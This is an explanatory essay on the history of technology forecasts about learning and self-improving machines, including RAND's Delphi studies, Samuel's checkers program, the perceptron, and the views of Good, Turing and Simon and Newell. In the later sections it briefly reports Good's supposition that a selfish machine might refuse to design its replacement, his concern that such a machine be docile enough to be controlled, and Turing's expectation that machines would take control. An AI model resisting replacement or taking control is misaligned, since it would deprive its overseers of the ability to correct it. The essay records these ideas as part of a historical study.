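# How technology forecasts since the 1960s anticipated machines that learn and improve themselves

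## What is a technology foresight exercise, and what is a machine that learns?

A technology foresight exercise is an organised attempt, usually by a government, a company or a research institute, to predict which technologies will arrive, when, and with what effects. Since the early 1960s, organisers have asked experts when a machine would learn from experience, write its own programs or improve its own design. The answers range from those of a RAND Corporation panel in 1964 to surveys of AI researchers in the 2020s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. To judge these forecasts, readers need to know how the organisers collected them and what the experts meant by "learning".

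### Why governments and firms began to forecast

Organised technology forecasting grew out of military planning. After the Second World War, American officers and politicians wanted to link military operations more closely with new technology, and *Delphi technique* (McKiernan, 2007) traces the founding of RAND in 1946 to that wish. RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, worked first on defence and later on social questions. Its staff soon met problems that no scientific law covered, so any numerical model rested on guesswork. Because they still had to give advice, they turned to experts' judgment.

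By the 1960s civilian planners wanted forecasts too. Olaf Helmer, one of the RAND researchers who developed the new methods, listed the reasons in *Analysis of the Future* (1967). He thought technology was changing so fast that people would have to adapt several times in one life. He also thought long-range planning had lost its association with state socialism, and that many in the West now believed they could not compete with the Communist bloc without it. Helmer was promoting a method as well as describing a trend, but firms did take up the idea. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes an exercise at the American company TRW, where 27 technologists gave the company's planners a list of about 400 technical events likely within twenty years, each with a date.

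### How a Delphi study works

Many of these exercises used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the method to the early 1950s, when a group of logicians and mathematicians at RAND ran experiments on how well groups of experts could predict. According to *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), Dalkey and Helmer added the decisive feature, repeated questioning with controlled feedback, in 1953.

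In a Delphi experiment on nuclear war, seven experts chose industrial targets and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a given amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the target country was the United States, and the group consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. Brown puts the final ratio at about 3 to 1, but heise online gives a final range of 167 to 360, which is nearer 2 to 1. The work stayed secret for about a decade. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described it in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and said the aim was to obtain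 the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. In 1964, Helmer and Theodore Gordon applied the method to long-range technological forecasting, with automation among their six subjects.

The usual procedure has four rounds. In the first, each expert answers alone, and in some studies also rates their own competence on each question. In the second, the organisers send everyone the median (the middle answer) and the quartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers). Experts may revise their answers, but must give a reason if their new answer falls outside the quartile range. The third questionnaire includes a summary of those reasons, and experts who remain outside the range must explain why the opposing arguments did not persuade them. In the last round, the panel sees these criticisms and answers once more.

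Suppose, as an invented example, that in 1965 the organisers give a panel of seven engineers an item, which is a development whose date the panel must estimate: "a household robot that clears a table and washes the dishes". They ask each engineer for a fifty-per-cent year, the year by which the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the item will have happened.

| Respondent | First round | After feedback |
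|---|---|---|
| A | 1975 | 1980 |
| B | 1978 | 1982 |
| C | 1980 | 1985 |
| D | 1985 | 1988 |
| E | 1990 | 1990 |
| F | 2005 | 1995 |
| G | 2040 | 2040 |
| **Median** | **1985** | **1988** |
| **Quartile range** | **1978–2005** | **1982–1995** |

When the seven answers are put in order, the fourth is the median, and by a common convention the second and sixth mark the ends of the quartile range. A and G fall outside that range, so they explain their answers. A points out that factory arms already pick up small parts. G replies that no machine can find a wet glass on a crowded table. G's argument leads A, B, C and D to give slightly later dates. F, who had no firm view, moves towards the middle, and G keeps the same date. The median forecast becomes three years later, and the quartile range narrows from 27 years to 13.

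The median does not depend on how extreme G's answer is. It would stay at 1985 even if G had written "never", while the first-round mean would rise from 1993 to 2002 if G had written 2100. The wording of the question matters as much. An engineer whose fifty-per-cent year is 1985 expects to be too early half the time, so a robot that arrives in 1990 does not by itself prove the forecast was bad. If the question asks only for "the year", the respondent may name the earliest possible date, the most likely one, or a safe one. Helmer describes the question to his automation panel this way, as an estimate of the year when a machine would become available, with no probability attached.

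The reasons for anonymity came from research on committees. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) cites studies in which the person who talked most largely determined the group's opinion, although influence over the group did not correlate significantly with competence in the problem. Committees also spend time on irrelevant talk and reward compromise. Private questionnaires remove the dominant speaker's advantage, the organisers' summaries cut out irrelevant talk, and taking the median of the answers removes the need for participants to agree.

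RAND tested these claims on students, using almanac questions whose answers the experimenters could look up. In the largest series, 14 groups gave about 13,000 answers. Dalkey found that face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate worse more often than better, while anonymous feedback did the reverse. The contribution of the feedback itself is less clear. In an earlier trial, 23 people received the usual summaries, while 11 others answered the same twenty questions again without a reminder of their first answers. The second group converged about as much on most questions and was just as accurate, so reconsidering the questions may account for much of the effect.

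A narrow quartile range also calls for care because, as Helmer himself observed, having to justify an outlying answer moved people without strong convictions towards the median. F in the example moved this way without learning anything about robots. Dalkey conceded that for forecasts nobody can yet check, "all we can say is that opinions do converge". Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called the conventional method scientifically unvalidated.

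Other kinds of forecast lack this exchange between experts. A one-round survey would end with the middle column of the table. The range would stay wide and the other experts would never see G's argument, though the seven answers would stay independent of one another. A trend extrapolation needs no panel. The forecaster takes a series of past measurements, such as the price of a robot arm in each year, and extends the line, assuming the trend will continue. A machine that does not yet exist has no such series, so the forecaster has to pick a stand-in such as computing speed. A scenario is a connected story of how events might unfold, for instance how kitchens and domestic work would change if cheap robots came early. It does not need a date or a probability, and it helps planners prepare for events that they can imagine but cannot predict.

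### Learning, self-programming and self-improvement

A panel's date means little unless the item is clear, and items about "learning" machines have often mixed four different things.

In *machine learning*, a program improves its performance through data or experience, without a person rewriting its rules. For example, when the user of a junk-mail filter marks some messages as junk, the program counts which words appear in them, always by the same method, and sorts the next batch better.

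*Self-programming* means that a machine writes or rewrites programs, including its own. A spreadsheet does this on a small scale when a user types the initials for two names in a column and the software writes a formula that converts the rest. Such software need not get better at anything, however many formulas it writes.

*Self-improvement* means a machine improving its own abilities, or the methods by which it or its successors learn. Read loosely, this covers every machine that learns, which is one source of the confusion. The case is clearer when the learning method itself changes, as it would if the mail filter spent each night trying different ways of counting words and adopted whichever one learned fastest from the user's marks.

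*Recursive self-improvement* adds the condition that each gain makes the next one easier or faster. For example, a machine might design its successor in twelve months, the successor might design a better one in nine, and that one might need only six. If the intervals were twelve, eighteen and thirty months instead, because the easy gains came first, the machines would still be improving themselves, but not recursively. A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect the first three developments soon and recursive self-improvement never.

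### The learning machines that existed by 1962

Machine learning was already a working technique when the first panels met. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at the computer company IBM, had been writing programs that played checkers (draughts) since 1952, and in 1956 he demonstrated on television a program that learned. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who had programmed it.

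The program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it could reach a score. The score was a weighted sum,

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆,

in which each *x* measured some feature of the board, such as control of the centre or freedom to move, and each *w* set how much that feature counted. The program counted the advantage in pieces separately, with a weight that Samuel fixed by hand. Working back from the scored positions, on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine, the program picked its move.

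The program learned by changing the *w*'s. At each turn it compared the score it had stored for the board at its previous move with the score it now obtained for the current board by looking ahead. Suppose the stored score was +3 and the new one +10. The new score reflected more of the game, so the stored one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the machine's favour needed more weight. If the new score was lower, the program made the opposite correction. It kept a running record of how well the sign of each feature's contribution matched the direction of these errors, and set the weights from that record. When a feature repeatedly matched worst, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list of 22 and replaced it with the feature at the top.

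For practice the program played against a copy of itself. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its scoring. After three defeats, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero in case Alpha had settled on a poor strategy. Alpha won 16 of 28 test games. It lost five of the last seven, but Beta was improving too, and human opponents by then rated the play "better-than-average". Samuel called the learning erratic, and after the 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. His 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay checker masters.

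By the definitions above, this is only machine learning. Samuel supplied the rules, the goal, the procedure for adjusting weights and all 38 features. He thought the program should generate its own features, but wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory way to make it do so.

Samuel distinguished his approach from another, in which a randomly connected network would learn its behaviour through reward and punishment. He expected the network approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but not soon. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, was already working on such networks with money from the US Office of Naval Research. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a system with three parts: a "retina" of points that respond to light, a layer of association units randomly connected to the retina, and a few response units. An association unit fires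 when the excitatory and inhibitory signals reaching it add up to at least a fixed threshold. Each association unit also has a "value", which sets how strongly it contributes to a response.

At first, the response to a picture is random. Reinforcement then raises the values of the units that were active, so the same picture, or one that activates many of the same units, is more likely to produce the same response. In a version where values can also fall, an experimenter can reward right answers and punish wrong ones. These values are precursors of weights, the numbers that training adjusts in a modern neural network, although modern networks assign a weight to each connection rather than a value to each unit.

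Simulations on an IBM 704, the same model of computer that Samuel used, confirmed the main predictions of the theory. A perceptron could classify pictures it had not been shown before if it had enough units and the classes were distinct. It generally could not handle relations, as in "name the object left of the square". Rosenblatt concluded that this kind of abstraction would need a system more advanced in principle.

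Reports of this work soon reached writers on public policy. Donald Michael's essay *Cybernation*, written for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research centre in California, dealt mostly with unemployment, leisure and democratic control. He coined "cybernation" to cover both automation and computers. Michael (1962) stated as fact in the opening pages that machines could learn from past experience with their environment. One of his two examples was the perceptron. The other came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had written of machines that could outplay their programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours, a description that fits Samuel's program.

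Michael offered these machines as evidence of successful work on "computers that can program themselves", although both only learned and neither wrote a program. He left out the limits their inventors had reported. He then forecast that within two decades, machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking as well as most middle-level employees who are supposed to use their minds. Beyond that, Michael wrote, there was "no basis for knowing where this process will stop". In two pages, the essay moves from adjustable weights to open-ended growth without explaining how a machine that learned checkers would become better at learning.

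## What did RAND's 1964 Delphi study forecast about learning machines?

In 1963 Helmer and Theodore Gordon, a consultant to RAND, began asking panels of experts when they expected future developments. They published the results in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). The automation panel expected computers with "motivation by education" to come off production lines in the 1980s, and gave even odds that a machine would score above 150 on IQ tests by 1990. The study gave no date for a machine that writes its own programs or improves its own design, because neither was on the final lists for science and automation.

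### Who answered, and how

The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population control, automation, space progress, war prevention and weapon systems. The organisers approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents worked for RAND, 35 as employees and seven as consultants.

The panelists were 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, nine social scientists, five writers, four operations analysts and one military officer. Those from outside RAND who let it print their names included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the mathematician Richard Hamming, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the philosopher Carl Hempel. The roster has no heading for computer specialists and does not match names to panels, so readers cannot tell how many of the automation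 forecasters had ever worked with a learning program.

Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The organisers received 348 replies in all, an average of 14.5 per panel in each round. The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth.

The automation panel's membership also changed a great deal. RAND sent every respondent the questionnaires for all six panels, and some people volunteered answers to another panel's questions. The organisers then counted them as members of that panel too. The published participation rates for automation are consistent with 26 people having taken part, of whom four answered all four questionnaires and 11 answered only one. At least nine of the 19 people who answered the last questionnaire had not answered the second. Gordon and Helmer thought that this turnover made agreement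 harder to reach, and that the volunteers slightly diluted the judgment of the best-informed members.

The procedure was a form of the Delphi method, but in the first round panel members proposed developments instead of estimating dates. The organisers sorted the proposals into a list. In the second round, each respondent spread 100 percentage points over a series of periods to show when an item might happen. The organisers used these figures to estimate the year by which each person gave the item a fifty-per-cent chance of happening.

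The periods on the science panel's form grew longer further into the future, from three years (1965–68) to sixteen (1997–2013). Suppose a respondent gave an item a 40 per cent chance of happening before 1997 and another 40 per cent chance between 1997 and 2013. If the second 40 per cent were spread evenly over the sixteen years, the total would reach 50 per cent in 2001, a quarter of the way through the period. The respondent never wrote "2001" and might have rejected it as too exact.

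In the third and fourth rounds the organisers announced the points on which they saw a consensus and asked again about some of the others. They now asked directly for the 50-per-cent year and for the year by which the respondent felt 90 per cent confident. The science panel, for example, started with 49 items. After the second round the organisers found reasonable agreement on 10 and used their own discretion to pick 17 of the other 39 for more questions. A development could therefore disappear from the study because the panel disagreed about it and the organisers found it less interesting.

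### Computers with "motivation by education"

The item closest to a learning machine, in the automation panel's second questionnaire, was "construction on a production line of computers with 'motivation by education'", with a note in brackets that the machines might have individual differences. The organisers listed it under manufacturing, business and commerce, between air traffic control and automated highways. They dropped the note from the final list and did not explain the phrase in either version.

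On one reading, these are computers that acquire their behaviour through training after they leave the factory. Samuel's checkers program and Rosenblatt's perceptron already learned from experience, but they were research systems. The item adds mass production, in which a manufacturer would build many identical machines for buyers to train. The words in brackets fit this reading well, since two identical machines would behave differently after different training.

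The word "motivation" suggests something more ambitious, a computer that might acquire its goals from its teachers through education, as a child comes to care about neat handwriting. Neither Samuel's program, whose goal he had fixed, nor the perceptron did anything like that. But a respondent who knew Rosenblatt's work might have taken "motivation" to mean only the rewards and punishments an experimenter used to correct a perceptron.

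These readings call for different dates. A respondent who pictured a trainable office machine could reasonably have answered "1975", while one who pictured a machine with acquired wishes could have answered "never". The median combines the answers without showing which machine each respondent had in mind. One respondent complained that the study's descriptions were "so brief and vague" that the guesses were hard to interpret, and that people with identical views on technology and politics could end up at opposite ends of the range. Gordon and Helmer largely accepted the point, writing that many of their questions, perhaps even a majority, were ambiguous. They added that more precise wording would have required legalistic language that put respondents off.

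All of these readings fall under machine learning. The education comes from outside the computer, and nothing in the item implies that the computer writes programs or finds better ways to learn. The item also concerns manufacture, so a single successful laboratory machine would not satisfy it.

The study's chart of automation forecasts puts the median date for a learning computer between 1979 and 1990. The organisers gave exact figures only for items they discussed elsewhere in the text, and they did not discuss this one. However, the chart lists its 25 items in order of their medians. The learning computer is fifteenth, after automatic management decisions (twelfth, with a median of 1979) and before the IQ machine (eighteenth, with a median of 1990). A later tabulation of the results gives its median as 1986. On the chart, it comes between the automated interpretation of medical symptoms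 and the widespread use of robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection.

On the modest reading, the panel expected industry to need roughly two decades to turn an existing laboratory technique into a mass product. On the ambitious reading, it expected researchers to invent something new and manufacturers to mass-produce it within the same two decades. Only ten people answered the questionnaire in which the item first appeared, and no later round had more than 19 replies.

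### From "the most significant intelligence on earth" to an IQ test

In the same questionnaire, the organisers also asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, a much bolder item that they put under social developments. About ten people answered, and the quartile range of their answers extended to "never", so at least a quarter of them did not expect the probability ever to reach 50%.

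The science panel received almost the same item. In the panel's third questionnaire, the organisers listed it among the points of broad agreement and gave the consensus as not for decades, if ever. The same list included breeding intelligent animals for low-grade labour and using telepathy for communication. Both of those reached the panel's final chart, but the item on machine intelligence did not.

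In the automation panel's third questionnaire, the organisers reworded the question, asking instead when a machine would be available that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast was now 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. In the fourth questionnaire, they added that "comprehends" referred only to behaviour, meaning the ability to answer questions printed in English and possibly accompanied by diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the quartile range narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

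Gordon and Helmer gave this sequence as an example of what they had hoped to achieve by removing ambiguities, and wrote that the figures "speak for themselves". They admitted that they could not show a general pattern of success. Even this one example, though, combines two quite different changes.

The rewording between the third and fourth rounds clarified the question. Respondents now had to judge a machine only by its answers, without worrying about whether it really understood anything. The range shrank from 40 years to 16. Some of the narrowing may have come from the change in the panel, which returned four more questionnaires than in the previous round.

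The rewording between the second and third rounds replaced one development with another. A machine could score 160 on an IQ test and still be unable to run a laboratory, win an argument or choose a problem worth solving, and few people would then call it the most significant intelligence on earth. A respondent could consistently have answered "never" to the original item and "1990" to its replacement. Because nobody asked the panel the original question again, its final date does not show that its members had become more confident about machines overtaking people.

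The median for another item in the study moved by 67 years under such conditions. In the second questionnaire, the organisers asked the science panel when drugs that control personality would be in popular use, and the median answer was 2050. They then specified non-narcotic drugs that produce particular psychological effects, and the median fell to 2000. After a further revision, it fell to 1983. The organisers suspected that the sharper wording had narrowed the range of answers, but they were less sure that it explained the shift in the median. They could not separate the causes because the panel was small and its members had changed.

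The IQ item also does not specify how the machine would work. A machine would qualify whether programmers had written rules for every type of test question or it had learned from examples. One argument for an early date in the last questionnaire was that problems such as general pattern recognition would have been solved by then, which suggests that some respondents were thinking of research on perception. Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron for pattern recognition, so whoever made the argument probably expected the IQ machine to build on machines of that kind. Still, the item sets a level of performance and does not require the machine to improve after reaching it.

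### Management decisions, brain links and exploring robots

Three other subjects bear on machine intelligence, although none requires a machine that learns.

The first, in date order, was the widespread use of automatic decision-making by management, for both industrial and national planning. The automation panel's median date was 1979, with a quartile range of 1977 to 1997. A quarter of the panel chose a year between 1977 and 1979, while another quarter chose 1997 or later. Some of this disagreement may have come from different readings of "decision-making". The item covered both calculating how much stock to order, which firms could quickly adopt, and deciding whether to build a steelworks, which was a more distant prospect. It did not specify whether a manager had to approve the result. The organisers also saw military uses, in procurement planning and in directing combat.

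The automation and science panels were both asked about a "man-machine symbiosis" that would let people extend their intelligence through an electromechanical connection between the brain and a computer. The automation panel's median was 2010 and the science panel's was 2020. The ten-year difference means little, since the automation panel's quartile range ran from 1985 to 2600 and the science panel's from 1990 to "never". After the science panel's second round, the organisers noted that members might be interpreting the question differently. They later cited the item as one on which repeated questioning had failed to produce agreement.

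The year 2600 partly reflects the chart's scale, which was compressed after 2020. The next marks stood for 2025, 2035, 2050 and 2100, and the last stood for the year 3000 or never. The report cautioned that exact dates so far ahead had little meaning. It would be safer to read "2600" as the answer of people who thought the link possible in principle but could not connect it with anything under way in 1964. Still, this is the only item discussed here in which technology increases intelligence, though the intelligence is a person's.

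The space panel's second questionnaire asked about intelligent, decision-making robots for exploration, and its third asked about such robots in hostile environments. The organisers then dropped the item. Replies had diverged widely, and the organisers concluded that these robots would probably develop gradually, so nobody could predict when they would arrive without a much more specific question. For instance, the panel could have been asked when a vehicle on the Moon would first choose a path around a boulder without instructions from Earth.

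The final automation chart also left out other broad items that the panel had considered in the second round, such as computer systems that would make most legal decisions and an understanding of the human brain gained from studying computers. It did include the automated lookup of legal information. The chart therefore gives a somewhat tamer picture of the panel's ideas than the earlier questionnaires do. But the organisers did not cut broad items consistently, since they kept automatic management decisions, which are at least as broad as legal ones, and the learning computer with its unexplained phrase.

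Gordon and Helmer had doubts about their selection of items. Critics objected that reporting medians and quartiles works against a person with an unusual view, who may turn out to be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that the method gives such a person a chance to persuade the others, but conceded that they had not given dissenters enough opportunity to state and defend their reasons. They thought that with another round they might have kept items they had rejected early. They also acknowledged that they had asked for exact dates for things that would happen gradually. They had used that difficulty as a reason to drop the exploring robots, although the spread of automatic management decisions was also gradual.

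### How uncertainty grew with distance

The organisers found that panel members tended to disagree more about events they expected further in the future. Among items with a median date no later than 2020, the quartile range was on average about as long as the time from 1964 to the median. For an event expected in 20 years, the middle half of the answers would typically span about 20 years.

The median usually stood about a third of the way from the early end of the range. If an item's median lies *x* years ahead, the average range therefore starts

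*x* − *x*/3 = 2*x*/3

years ahead and ends

*x* + 2*x*/3 = 5*x*/3

years ahead. Gordon and Helmer used the example of an event with a median of 2000, which was 36 years away. Its range would begin 24 years ahead, in 1988, and end 60 years ahead, in 2024.

The table applies this average to the items about machines and compares the results with the panels' answers. The last column is calculated from the rule, starting in 1964.

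| Item | Panel | Median | Quartile range | Range from the average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic management decisions | Automation | 1979 | 1977–1997 | 1974–1989 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | Automation | 1990 | 1984–2000 | 1981–2007 |
| Direct brain-computer link | Automation | 2010 | 1985–2600 | 1995–2041 |
| Direct brain-computer link | Science | 2020 | 1990–never | 2001–2057 |

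The panel agreed on the IQ machine more closely than the rule would suggest, with a range of 16 years instead of 26. The item had been reworded twice by then, and the second rewording had given it an unusually clear test. The range for management decisions was longer than average, at 20 years instead of 15, and the rule does not hold at all for brain links.

For a learning computer with a median forecast of 1986, the rule gives a range from about 1979 to 2001. An average item forecast that far ahead would have had this range, but an item with several possible meanings could easily have had a wider one.

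Quoting only the medians makes the panel sound surer than it was. For items with a median no later than 2000, the time to the ninety-per-cent year was typically 1.8 times the time to the fifty-per-cent year. The IQ machine's median was 26 years ahead, so at that ratio respondents would have been 90 per cent confident only that it would exist by about 2011. For a learning computer dated 1986, the equivalent year would be about 2004.

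Repeated questioning reduced the disagreement. Across the science, automation, space and weapons panels, the quartile range of a typical repeated item fell to about five-eighths of its original length. For automation it fell to 73 per cent, the smallest reduction of the four. The organisers said it was an open question whether a round-table discussion would have produced as much agreement, or agreement as well reasoned.

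The panels also differed in how far ahead they looked. Half of the automation panel's median dates fell within about 20 years, compared with 10 years for weapons and 25 for science. The number of automation dates rose smoothly to a peak in the decade from 1975 to 1984, then declined. A mid-1980s date for the learning computer was therefore ordinary for this panel and does not suggest that its members thought the machine especially remote.

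### Computers as "colleagues", and the world of 2000

In their comments on the results, Gordon and Helmer listed ideas they had not expected. One was the use of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves. Another was the direct joining of people and machines.

The idea of computers as colleagues came from the science panel, which considered eight possible changes in how scientists work. The panel strongly agreed that four were both desirable and likely: automated retrieval of scientific information, more cooperation between disciplines, more basic research in government-funded programmes, and education that crossed subject boundaries. Intelligent machines as colleagues was not among them, and the organisers recorded the idea as a surprise and gave it no date. The study did not say what such a machine would do, but a research colleague would presumably suggest problems and criticise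 answers, which is more than an IQ test requires.

The automation panel also spent much of its time on unemployment caused by machines. Almost all of its members considered this a very serious problem. A third of them expected social upheavals, while the majority thought that measures such as retraining and creating new kinds of jobs would prevent severe disruption. The organisers warned that in a highly automated economy only the ablest people might be needed as managers, and that society might have to treat earning a living as a privilege. One respondent, however, wrote that technological change was no faster than it had been over the previous hundred years and had no relation to the level of employment.

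The organisers combined forecasts from all six panels into short sketches of the future. In the sketch for 1984, automation ranges from many services to some management decisions, libraries find and copy documents automatically, and machines translate languages. In the sketch for 2000, robots do many menial jobs and there are "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The world in that sketch has about 5.1 billion people, large-scale ocean farms, nuclear fusion power and regional weather control. People have landed on Mars, and there is mining on the Moon.

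Neither sketch includes computers with "motivation by education". Their median date made them eligible for the second, but Gordon and Helmer included only the items they considered most significant, so the omission suggests that they did not see the learning computer as a turning point. Since the high-IQ machine does appear, they seem to have been more impressed by what a computer could do on a test than by its ability to change afterwards.

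The organisers' sketch of 2100 includes household robots, automated highways and the brain-computer link. It does not fully match the automation panel's dates. That panel's item on robot services mentioned household work, and its position on the chart puts the median forecast at 1990 or earlier. The organisers stressed that the panels had reached no consensus about such a distant time, and they offered the sketch as a record of what thoughtful people found conceivable.

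They were similarly cautious about the study as a whole. By "forecasting" they meant mapping out possible futures rather than predicting one, although they used chapter titles such as "Automation predictions". They claimed no reliability for the dates and said that such a study could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs, but could only narrow down the timing of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present. One respondent went further and argued that nobody could successfully predict the future, because it depended on discoveries and inventions not yet made.

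Helmer kept to this modest view of individual dates. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) presented forecasts for the year 2000 only to illustrate a discussion of how forecasting helps to shape society. In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, Helmer (1977) accepted that forecasts were often inaccurate, but argued that readers should not judge them by the uncertainty they convey. That defence works better for the IQ machine than for the learning computer, because planners could use 1984–2000 as a rough period in which to prepare for a machine that passes a known test, but had to decide what computers with "motivation by education" were before they could prepare for them.

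## Who forecast machines that improve themselves, and on what grounds?

RAND's panels gave no date for machines that improve their own design, but the British statistician Irving John Good had already guessed in 1962 that such machines would arrive in 1978. Individual authors like Good brought self-improvement into forecasting, and they argued much more carefully about what these machines would do than about when anyone would build them.

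### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

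Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces this passage with a note on the paper's history. Good gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the published version in May 1964, the year RAND's study came out.

The definition supports one round of improvement. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can build, a better designer should be able to build a better one. An explosion needs many rounds, and the definition leaves open how large the later gains would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain approaches

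10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 10 / (1 − ½) = 20

units, however long the machines continue. If each redesign instead adds 1.2 times as much as the last, ten redesigns add about 260 units, and the total has no limit. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which assumes something closer to the second case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, later treated Good's argument as a question about growth rates when a machine reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent.

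The argument also assumes that designing better machines depends mainly on thought. If a factory needed two years to build each new machine, even a brilliant designer would improve on people's work only slowly.

Good paid most attention to a more basic premise, that people could build the first machine at all. He thought they would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. The section containing his famous argument takes up about four pages of the paper, and the next forty cover subjects such as how brains represent meaning and recall information. He also replied to Vivian Bowden, a British physicist, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person when people could produce human brains by having children. Good answered that if such a machine were possible, doubling its cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. This assumption mattered because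 a long and expensive gap between ordinary and ultraintelligent machines would delay the explosion even after machines had matched people.

In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to advance faster than ever before at that point.

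Good considered some ways this could fail. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. There might also be a ceiling on machines' abilities. In that case they would translate languages, search for information and write uninspired poetry at great speed, but any explosion in science would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but gave no calculation. In a note he passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments with small artificial neural networks could be very misleading about large ones. Good's first step, from lizard to baby, depended on going from a small network to a large one.

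He introduced the 1978 date with the words "For what it is worth, my guess". His only supporting figures concerned cost, and they don't determine a year. He wrote that the human cerebral cortex has about 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. That makes about a trillion branches for a machine to imitate. He expected future electronic components to work about a million times as fast as a neuron, so he suspected that his cost estimate was too high.

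In the later paper, Good named no single year. He thought the odds were better than even that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended, and that they would need to invent nothing after it. His fifty-per-cent year was therefore 2000 or earlier. He may not have become less optimistic since 1962, because a person can name 1978 as a best guess and still give only slightly better than even odds of success by 2000. In both versions, the date is a judgement he doesn't argue for. His argument concerns what would happen after the first ultraintelligent machine, and would be just as strong if that machine arrived in 2300.

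### Turing's child machine

Good's plan to educate a machine resembles one that Alan Turing, the British mathematician, had proposed twelve years earlier. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play this game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

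Turing estimated that the program would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years could finish the job, provided they threw nothing away:

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 billion digits.

Turing's calculation shows that the task was not absurdly large, but it cannot support his date, because he assumed the fifty years. With 120 people instead of sixty, the same calculation would give twenty-five years. The date rests on his judgement, which he made plausible with an argument about effort.

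Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make it easier to program than an adult's. Teachers would use rewards, punishments and a language for giving the machine instructions. Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. Experimenters would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. He likened this process to evolution, with changes to the machine in place of mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster than evolution.

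In this scheme the machine learns, while people improve its design. Under Good's proposal to teach the machine its own construction, the machine would improve its design too. Turing came close to the same idea elsewhere in his paper. He wrote that a machine could help write its own programs and modify them after observing the results of its own behaviour. He called these possibilities of the near future, an early forecast of self-programming, though he gave no year.

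*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He expected machines to take control "at some stage". The timeline traces Good's intelligence explosion argument back to 1959. Like Good, Turing predicted a fast transition after an unspecified starting point, but in the quoted remarks he did not say that machines would design their successors.

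### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology and Allen Newell of RAND made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

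None of the four forecasts requires a machine that learns. A program could win at chess with fixed rules that its programmers wrote. But Simon and Newell wrote that some machines already thought, learned and created, and that these abilities would increase rapidly until, "in a visible future", machines could handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

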